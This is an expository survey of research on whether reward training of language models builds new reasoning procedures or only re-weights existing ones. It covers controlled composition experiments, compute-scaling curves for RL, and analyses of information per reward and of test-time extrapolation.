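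## Training experiments in which the starting skills are known

Re-weighting individual steps can raise a model's success rate far more than re-weighting whole solutions. Suppose a problem takes six steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, which multiplies the odds of success on each step by 81, the model solves the problem 53% of the time. If the re-weighting formula applied the same factor to complete solutions instead, the model would succeed only 81 times in a million.

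The calculation assumes that each step is rewarded separately, because the model would almost never earn a reward given only for complete solutions. It also assumes that a model that can do a step when asked can do it in the middle of a longer solution.

Both assumptions are hard to check with an ordinary model because its pretraining text is so large and poorly documented that nobody knows which steps or complete solutions it contained. Researchers therefore use small artificial settings, such as a set of invented functions or an invented grammar, in which they control what the model learns before reward training starts.

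### Combining functions

Yuan and colleagues gave meaningless names, such as func_16, to 25 functions that change a string of letters. Func_16 removes adjacent repeats, so it turns "tihess" into "tihes". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting prompts and solutions. From then on, the model had to remember what each function did.

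The researchers then divided the functions into two sets. The second stage of training used problems built from one set, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and the tests used combinations of functions from the other. They compared reward training with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates only its own correct attempts.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
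|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rewards on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The first row is evidence against the assumption that skill at single steps carries over into longer solutions. That model applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time, so it should have solved about 81% of the two-function problems if the steps were independent. On three-function problems, it ignored the need to combine functions in more than half of its answers and misread how the functions were nested in most of the others. After training with rewards on two-function problems, the model no longer ignored the need to combine functions, and its most common error was applying a single function incorrectly.

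The model also generalised, though only weakly, to longer chains than any in its training, with about 15% accuracy on four functions. If its errors on each function were independent, 64% accuracy on two functions would imply about 51% on three, nearly twice the actual figure.

On five-function problems, the trained model's pass@k lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues suspect that many crossings come from testing models on problems they could already solve, where training has little to add.

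Reward training on combinations of string functions also helped models with Countdown, a number puzzle. None of the models had reward training on Countdown itself, but some had learned its basic arithmetic through fine-tuning. Those models solved about 17% of three-number puzzles without the string training and 35% with it. A model with the string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown with rewards can solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and form expressions with shapes that were absent from training. They learn balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and stay unreliable on expressions whose nesting is all on the right.

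The weak point in Yuan's design is the starting model. The functions were new to Llama, but its pretraining text must have included many nested function calls. It also solved about 5% of the three-function problems when reward training began, so it could already combine functions, though rarely. A supporter of the re-weighting view could say that training only strengthened a general habit of evaluating nested calls from the inside out.

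### How shortcuts form

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection and avoid it by training a small model from scratch. They use a grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into certain longer strings, and each of those strings contracts back to one letter. If b can expand into dff, for example, then dff contracts to b. They pretrained the model on random chains of single expansions and contractions.

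In reward training, the model then had to contract a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the final letter and the format, and no program checked whether each step was legal. At the easiest of five levels, a solution that makes one contraction at a time just fits within the limit. Each harder level needs one more contraction than the last, so at those levels the model can finish only by taking shortcuts.

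With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. It made more than 32,000 attempts at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there was below about 1 in 11,000. After reward training, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step the model wrote, and they found that training went through phases:

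1. **Strengthening.** For roughly the first 5,000 updates, successful solutions consisted mainly of single contractions, which became more reliable.
2. **Chunking.** The model began to merge several contractions into one step. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it could go straight from bae to a. These merged steps outnumbered single contractions by about update 12,500. Steps that made two unrelated contractions at once appeared later.
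3. **Consolidation.** The model kept finding new merged steps, most of them around update 10,000, but increasingly reused old ones. By the end, most of the merged steps it wrote were ones it had used before.

Rejection fine-tuning was faster at first but levelled off. It didn't lack exploration, since the model trained this way tried plenty of shortcuts, but many of them were illegal. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to the failed attempts, which rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ attempts in a group succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO makes that step more likely when

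$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n} > 0$$

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an illegal shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it copies the shortcut from the two that contain it. This difference could also help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on Yuan's two-function problems, though nobody has checked.

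What the model could learn from rewards depended on how single steps were ordered in the pretraining chains. When contractions seldom followed one another, the model never reliably learned to merge them. Abdulsalam and colleagues also pretrained a control model on chains in which contractions were as common overall as in a successful run but less often came in a row, and that model did poorly too.

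The trained model found a way to fit a familiar kind of reduction within the token limit, which is a narrower achievement than solving a new kind of problem. But the limit can't fully explain the pretrained model's failures, because that model missed six of the 16 problems that did fit. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the prompt named the target letter. If it did, a model could have earned the reward just by writing that letter, which would make it more impressive that training suppressed illegal steps.

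A merged step in this grammar is also a fixed string, which the model could memorise. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary symbols and fine-tuned the model to remove one operation at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that needed merged steps, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasingly difficult levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. An exact check found no illegal steps in these solutions.

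The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised strings. It also correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X on seven of the nine circuits where this was possible, although training had never required that simplification. It closely resembles the two simplifications that training did require, because in all three a part of the expression has a constant value. The model had 11 opportunities to simplify "(X and Y) or X" to X, which has no constant part, and never did so. It therefore learned operations it could reuse, but only within one family of simplifications.

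### The edge of what a model can do

Yuan and Abdulsalam both trained on problems a little harder than the ones their models could reliably solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied that difficulty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. (This is not the Yue of the pass@k tests.) They generated word problems, on topics such as animals in a zoo, each with a known number of arithmetic operations. They then pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

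They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128, whichever range it used. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for ordinary benchmarks. On longer problems, the result depended on the training range. The best range was 11 to 14 operations, where the pretrained model still solved some problems within 128 attempts. Training there also improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model could hardly solve. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%.

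Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two sides of the debate have been studying problems of different difficulty. They advise developers to train a model on problems it usually fails but sometimes solves, and to choose new ones as it improves.

A second experiment tested how much the model must already know about a subject for reward training to help. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reward training did not help the model solve longer problems in it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting. But it had already practised long solutions in the first setting, so it mostly had to apply a known method to new material. Still, on the longer problems, its correct solutions more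 often had structures unlike those it had learned in the first setting.

The researchers also tried using part of the computation meant for reward training on more next-token prediction, with problems of 11 to 14 operations. With the same total computation, a mixture of both beat reward training alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Mixtures with a larger share of reward training did best on those problems, while mixtures with a smaller share had the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. It seems that prediction needed less computation to teach what the examples contained, and that reward training was better for going beyond them.

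### Runs that added nothing new

Other controlled experiments favour the re-weighting view. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and sets of worked solutions. Each set had a recognisable format. TinyGSM consisted of short Python programs, another set used a different style of code, and a third used ordinary language. The format of a model's answers therefore showed which part of the pretraining data it was drawing on.

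Once rewarded for correct answers to school arithmetic problems, the models quickly settled on one format and largely abandoned the others. In the main run with the smaller model, this happened during the first pass through the questions, when accuracy also rose fastest. By the end, pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) had fallen slightly. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the variety in formats and prevented that fall, with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

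Reward training usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. One pretrained model wrote 62% of its solutions in the second style of code and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and reward training switched it to TinyGSM. Another model was pretrained on twice as much of the second style. Its mix of formats before reward training was similar, and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but reward training settled on the second style and accuracy fell. Exact re-weighting could not have produced this failure, because it never lowers accuracy.

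The larger model fits the formula even less well. It came to answer in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Exact re-weighting would normally have left ordinary language in the minority. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. If so, the model must have become more accurate in that format during training, as well as using it more often.

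Some of the improvement went beyond format. Training on school arithmetic raised one of the larger models from 33.4% to 43.6% on MATH-500, whose problems are harder. The models that gained most had been pretrained on similar problems. *Echo Chamber* is good evidence that reward training amplifies what pretraining supplied, but it is a weak test of whether reward training can do more, because its training questions closely resembled the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found no gain in coverage on problems similar to the pretraining data.

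Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, ran a test more favourable to new combinations. They gave Qwen3-8B three pairs of coloured grids, and it had to write a program that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The programs use 119 basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring a grid, and are written in a specialised language that the model could not use before fine-tuning.

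They fine-tuned the model on 450 one-step programs and then ran GRPO with four different settings. None produced a useful number of two-step solutions, and pass@64 stayed at or below 1%. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model had produced no correct programs in 256,000 attempts, 512 at each of 500 two-step tasks. The argument that GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail therefore applies almost perfectly here.

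With 100 two-step programs added to the fine-tuning data, the model solved about 20% of two-step tasks within 64 attempts. GRPO raised this by 2.1 points, but the advantage had disappeared by 512 attempts. With 250 two-step programs in the fine-tuning data, the model started at 35%, and GRPO brought no detectable gain at any number of attempts. Giving partial credit for correct pieces of a program didn't help either. GRPO also re-weighted programs poorly here, raising the log-probability of incorrect programs three times as fast as that of correct ones.

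Fine-tuning worked only if the two-step training programs could not be replaced by a single step. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it 180 degrees. Fine-tuning on 100 programs with one-step equivalents like this left pass@64 below 1%. With programs that needed two steps, pass@64 reached only 7% when the three examples in the prompt might also fit a simpler program, and 18% when Ma and Anand chose examples that ruled out simpler programs.

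Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a similar result with chains of calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. Reward training on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan's finding. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that models trained with rewards on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both.

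### What separates the successes from the failures

To learn new ways to reason from reinforcement learning, a model might need to know the component skills already, to train on problems at the edge of its ability, or to get some reward at the start. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated the effect of knowing the component skills from the effect of getting early reward, using a simple task with two operations on a five-digit string. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48215 gives 82154, and applying G to that gives 12154. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

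Qu fine-tuned small models on different selections of examples, measured what they could do, and gave them all the same reward training. "Combinations" in the table are worked examples that use both operations:

| Model | Fine-tuning before rewards | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | Solved within 64 attempts, before rewards | One-attempt accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
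| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, then 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 18% | 6% → 45% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, then 100 combinations | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, then 300 combinations | 97% / 0% | 3% | 0.3% → 17% |

Being able to do each operation on its own was neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to learn from rewards. The model in the first row did both operations perfectly on their own but learned nothing from rewards, and a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, failed in the same way. The model in the last row scored zero when asked to do G alone, but it used G correctly in some longer solutions and improved from there when trained with rewards.

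Before reward training, Gemma solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough to start its enormous improvement, so Gemma is probably not an exception. Pass@k can therefore mislead people who use it to predict what training can do, since a model that scores zero on 150 test problems may still solve some of the training problems.

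The best single predictor in these experiments is whether the model ever earns a reward on the training problems. The "edge of ability" is largely the same condition, because Zhang, Neubig and Yue define it as the range where the pretrained model fails often but not always. Knowing the parts matters mostly because it makes the model likely enough to produce a complete solution. Qu admits that the experiments don't show whether measuring the parts predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

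The training problems must also require combining skills. Yuan's model often succeeded when rewarded on single functions, but it learned almost nothing about chains of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. They trained one group of models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences either improved performance on both kinds of task or worked about as well for single operations as training on them directly. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences.

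He and colleagues identified three things that make sequences hard and tested them in increasingly complex tasks. The first is length, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. The second is switching between operations. Models trained on single insertions and deletions did hardly better than untrained ones when a task mixed the two. The third is branching, which appears in the hardest tasks. The model must later combine the results of separate branches, so it has to retrieve something it worked out many lines before. Models that were nearly perfect on single operations scored almost zero on complete branching tasks, and even those trained on complete tasks got much worse as the tasks grew.

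They also prove a bound that helps explain why. If $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate on the single operations in its training, its chance of failing a complete task is at most

$$C \times \epsilon$$

where $C$ is large if the complete task leads to situations that are rare in single-operation training. For a task with $T$ steps, $C$ is at least $T$. A model with a 1% error rate could therefore fail a 30-step task up to 30% of the time even if training covered every situation in the right proportions. (With independent errors, it would fail 26% of the time.) If some situations hardly ever come up in training, the bound becomes too loose to promise anything. Branching tasks can create situations that single-operation training never contains, and then even a model with no errors on single operations might always fail the complete task.

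The six-step calculation leaves out this problem because it counts a step in the middle of a solution as the same task as the step alone. Training on short combinations gives the model some practice with the situations that arise partway through a solution, which may be why training on two-function problems helped Yuan's model with three and four functions.

These conditions don't explain every result. After fine-tuning on 100 two-step programs, Ma and Anand's model knew the parts, trained on combinations and earned rewards on some of them, so GRPO should have widened its coverage, but it did not. Ma and Anand think this is because pretraining contributed nothing to their task, whereas in other studies it may have supplied the ability to combine skills. But pretraining gave Abdulsalam's model no such help with its grammar, and rewards still extended what that model could do.

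A more likely explanation is that the tasks required different things of the model. A problem like func_2(func_16(x)) specifies which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to apply them. In the grid task, the model has to choose the operations itself. There are 119 of them, which gives up to 14,161 ordered pairs, although many don't fit together, and the model also has to choose their settings. In most of Ma and Anand's experiments, it had to write the program directly, without working out what the grid would look like after the first step, whereas the models in the successful studies wrote down intermediate results. Ma and Anand also tried fine-tuning on generated chains of thought, which did not improve the results, but they did not test free-form reasoning in which the model explores and backtracks. Running the grid task with a model that reasons that way would show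 whether reward training fails to help because the model has to choose the operations itself or because it doesn't write down intermediate results.

### From small worlds to ordinary models

The best evidence that these findings carry over comes from ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Models that trained with rewards on linked pairs did much better on chains of three than models that trained on the original problems:

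| Model size, in parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The models also improved on standard tests, so they learned more than how to handle linked problems. But the results are averages over single attempts, and the models trained on single problems already solved 40% to 70% of the chains. The experiment confirms that practice on combinations helps with longer combinations, but it doesn't show that training let the models solve problems the starting models couldn't. The June 2026 curriculum study by Cai and colleagues, which also trained models at the edge of their ability, comes closer to showing this, though its models had help from a teacher.

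He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test of tool use. Models trained on requests that needed one function call did poorly on requests that needed several, while models trained on requests that needed several did well on both kinds.

Other findings may not carry over to large models and real problems. Ordinary pretraining covers far more than the pretraining in any of these experiments, so a large model is more likely to reach a first success by chance, which would make reward training look better than it does in Ma and Anand's experiments. But real problems seldom list their steps the way Yuan's do. A mathematician usually has to discover which known results to combine, and in that respect the grid task, where reward training failed, is more realistic than Yuan's. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that also required unfamiliar skills, such as working in several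 dimensions, the gains were modest.

These experiments are also limited in scale. The models whose whole pretraining is known have at most 1 billion parameters, and *Echo Chamber* shows that even going from 150 million to 1 billion can change which behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies. The small worlds keep their training problems within a fixed range of difficulty, so none of them tests what happens if developers keep raising that range for as long as the model improves. The strongest form of the new-behaviour view relies on this continued increase in difficulty.

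## Returns to compute: what each view predicts

Small controlled experiments can show whether reinforcement learning ever teaches a model new ways to reason, but they can't show how much a company would gain by using ten or a hundred times as much compute for it. The two views predict different gains, so measurements of those gains are evidence about which view is right.

### The predictions

| What developers change | If reward training only re-weights | If reward training builds new procedures |
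|---|---|---|
| More reward training on the same base model | Gains level off at a ceiling set by the base model | The ceiling rises as tasks become longer, harder and more varied |
| More test-time compute | The trained model needs less compute for a given score, but its best score stays close to the base model's | The trained model reaches scores the base model can't reach on any practical budget |
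| Tasks outside the training domains | Gains appear only where the base model already had suitable reasoning | Procedures learned in one domain also work in others |
| A better base model | The ceiling rises, and nothing else raises it | The ceiling rises, but longer and broader reward training raises it too |

Some results would fit both views. Wide transfer can fit re-weighting, because if reward training makes a general habit such as checking more common, the habit should help wherever the base model knows enough to use it. A plateau can fit the new-behaviour view, because even a model that is building new procedures will stop improving on a fixed set of problems once the attempts in each group all pass or all fail. The best test is to give the same base model harder or more varied problems and see whether the ceiling rises.

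The re-weighting formula gives a more exact prediction for test-time compute. With β at 0.2, one attempt by the trained model is equivalent to at most about 148 attempts by the base model. If we plot the share of problems solved against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, re-weighting moves the curve left by at most a little over two factors of ten and does not change its maximum.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) draws a similar distinction for reasoning models in general. Moving the curve left reduces the compute needed for a given accuracy by a constant factor, while a higher plateau or a steeper slope would be a bigger advance. OpenAI's published curve for o1 doesn't show which of these happened, because between about 20% and 80% accuracy it has the same shape as the curves other researchers got from best-of-N sampling.

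As with pass@k, these predictions mean little without a limit on compute. Thane Ruthenis applies the point to mathematical discovery in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, noting that even a program that generated proofs at random would eventually make discoveries.

### Measured curves for reward training

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured what happens as reward training continues. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour). Most runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of reasoning. The researchers trained it on repeated passes through about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 similar problems held out of training.

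The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their standard recipe, which they call ScaleRL, the fitted values were $A$ = 0.61, $B$ = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542. When they raised the limit on the model's output from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the values became 0.645, 1.89 and 11,272. To see what these numbers mean, suppose that both runs start from a pass rate of 35%:

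| GPU-hours | Standard limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,542 | 48% | 37% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 54% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |
| Ceiling | 61% | 64.5% |

The standard run makes 90% of its gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours and improves by less than three points after that. The run with the longer limit scores lower until somewhere past 30,000 GPU-hours, then overtakes it. A team with only 16,000 GPU-hours would therefore choose the standard recipe, even though its ceiling is lower.

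Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and then continuing the run to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction. By the fitted values, doubling the compute added only about 5% of the run's total gain. The predicted ceiling depends a good deal on the choice of formula. A power law, the type of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same data, while the run was levelling off near 65%.

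What the re-weighting view needs to know is which changes move the ceiling. Khatri's group estimated it to within about two points:

| Change | Fitted ceiling before | Fitted ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer limit on output | 61% | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per update instead of 768) | 61% | 64.5% |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 71% |
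| Adding programming problems to the training | 61% | 59.5% |

The type of loss function also moved the ceiling in early tests. Other choices, such as how the algorithm normalises advantages and averages over tokens, mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Once the researchers had combined all their preferred settings, undoing any one of them moved the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling by no more than two points. This was true even of the precision fix, which had added nine points to a weaker recipe.

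The precision result counts against the strict claim that only pretraining can raise the ceiling. Reducing rounding error raised the ceiling by nine points with the same starting model, problems and rewards. But supporters of the re-weighting view can reply that a poor recipe stops short of the limit set by the base model, while good recipes converge on it. The similar ceilings in the combined recipe fit that reply. So does the result for the larger model, which had the largest effect in the table and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its reward-training compute.

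These runs are a weaker test of the new-behaviour view. The researchers dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, but never added harder ones. Adding programming broadened the training but did not raise the ceiling for mathematics, though two subjects are too few to test breadth well. The curves also track average pass rates instead of coverage, so at a ceiling of 61%, the model might be solving the remaining problems occasionally or never.

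Khatri's group leaves the relation between reward training, pretraining compute and model size for future work. One follow-up paper, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), studies how to allocate a budget for sampling attempts. For the same total number of attempts, Khatri's runs did about as well with more problems as with more attempts at each problem.

### How much can a model learn from one reward?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. He compares how many bits of information each kind of training offers the model. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

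In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of around 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of this from the context. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. In reward training, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns whether it passed. If it passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

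$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and only 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred attempts. When it never passes, the result carries no information, which is the problem of the failed group again.

If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, reward training therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. An agent working on a long task might write a million tokens before it gets a result, which would raise the ratio to about three million.

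This argument seems to favour re-weighting, since choosing among procedures that a model already has takes fewer bits than specifying a new one. The 13-parameter update that improved a model's school arithmetic fitted into 26 bytes. But the bits add up over a long run, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have supplied up to 5.3 million bits through the accuracy reward. That is about two-thirds of a megabyte, roughly the plain text of a novel, which is very little for a model with 671 billion parameters but enough to describe many procedures.

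It is also clearer that low information limits how fast a model learns than that it limits how far the model can get. Ord himself cites Go, where a game ends in a win or a loss, which is at most one bit, yet programs trained on such results went far beyond human play. He gives other reasons for caution, including that training can give partial credit and that much of what pretraining teaches is useless, like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

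Ord guesses that the shortage of information will affect the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. Pretraining on everything people have written brought abilities that nobody had aimed for, whereas reward training improves the skills developers choose to train. Training DeepMind's Atari agents on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another, although DeepMind had hoped they would transfer what they learned. Ord therefore expects a good score on one benchmark to be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities as companies rely more on rewards.

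Researchers who train these models disagree about whether this is happening. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a similar possibility, in which models become extremely good at whatever people can turn into a benchmark or training environment, and at little else. He thinks this is unlikely because, he says, reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He is close to the work, but he gives no measurements there to support the claim.

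Khatri and colleagues measured transfer, but only to tasks close to the training problems. Their models improved on AIME problems as well as on problems like those in training. With small batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while scores on problems like those in training kept rising. So even within mathematics, how well the gains transfer depends on the training recipe.

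### Ord's estimate of the returns

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the returns from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, a later reasoning model. In the o1 charts, a hundred times as much test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reward training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from each tenfold increase was roughly half as large for reward training, so by this estimate it would take about 10,000 times as much reward training to match the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute.

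The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. At 33 points for every hundredfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times as much reward training. On the longer o3 chart, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies a factor of about 7,000 for the same rise. Ord also found that o3, with roughly ten times as much reward training as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which fits his rule.

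He then asked how much reward training would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute each time. He equated that step with about 1,000 times as much test-time compute, and so with a million times as much reward training. This last figure depends heavily on the test-time estimate. Jones's measurements with Hex imply about 225 times as much test-time compute, which would reduce the million to about 50,000.

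Even 50,000 is a lot, but poor returns hardly mattered while reward training was a tiny part of the budget. A tenfold increase in reward training raises the total cost of training by only about 9% if reward training starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if the two start out equal. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4's reward training had reached the same scale as its pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. In November 2025 he expected at most another tenfold or hundredfold increase before cheap scaling ended.

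*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, objects that these slopes come from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lack numbers. It also points out that better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri's comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reward training efficient while it was still cheap, and later work has probably improved both the algorithms and the training tasks.

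Epoch AI agrees with Ord that for tasks a model can already do, adding test-time compute is often cheaper than more reward training, but adds that more reward training also lets models do tasks that no amount of test-time compute had made possible before. If that is right, there is no exchange rate between the two for those tasks, and one prediction of the new-behaviour view is correct. However, Epoch AI's examples come from successive commercial models, which may also differ in pretraining.

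### The forecast that growth would slow

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that the rapid scaling of reward training would soon slow. Reward training began as a small part of the compute budget, so it could grow much faster than the total, but only until it made up a large share of it.

The public figures suggest that this point was close. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reward training used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. One tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5%, and a second would raise it to nearly four times the pretraining compute. They also report that reward-training compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At that pace, reward training could not remain small relative to pretraining for more than one or two model generations.

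It is much harder to say whether the forecast came true. Leading companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and the most informative public figures on reward training's share, those for R1-Zero and Grok 4, date from 2025. The forecast was also about spending on reward training, which could grow more slowly without slowing progress. Ord had argued that scaling of pretraining had stalled, which would have left companies with little else to scale. But base models began to improve unusually fast in 2026, so continued progress since then doesn't show that reward training had better returns than Ord thought.

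A slowdown in total compute would be more serious. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It assumes that better algorithms also depend on investment in compute, and derives that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. The model does not distinguish between compute for pretraining and compute for reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to decide between the two views.

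### Thinking for longer than in training

Reward training can also change how much a model gains from extra test-time compute. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that can use only as much compute per task as they used in training from models that can use more. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per attempt during training. It might improve up to 100,000 tokens and then stop, or it might keep improving at a million or more. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

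A few unusually long attempts in training would blur this distinction, so he measures from a budget $N$ that ignores them. Tasks that used no more than $N$ each must account for 99% of all the compute spent in training. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which the model stops improving. The slope is the number $p$ in

$$\text{score at } F = f(N) + p\,[f(F) - f(N)]$$

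where $F$ is a budget larger than $N$ and $f$ is the trend measured below $N$, extended to larger budgets. For example, suppose a model scores 60% at $N$ and had been gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The old trend would put it at 80% with 100 times that budget. If it actually scores 70%, the slope is 0.5.

Tillman thinks there is good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate past their training budgets. In November 2026 he wrote that developers had begun to master extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. It should be easier where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or computer security. He expects it to improve with better ways of managing a long context and dividing work among several agents.

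Other evidence from 2026 supports his claim but doesn't test it directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute agents could use changed how capable they appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the best systems seemed to be improving. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI agents, sees some reason to think that new models make the most difference at high levels of spending. They reach certain scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached however much was spent on it.

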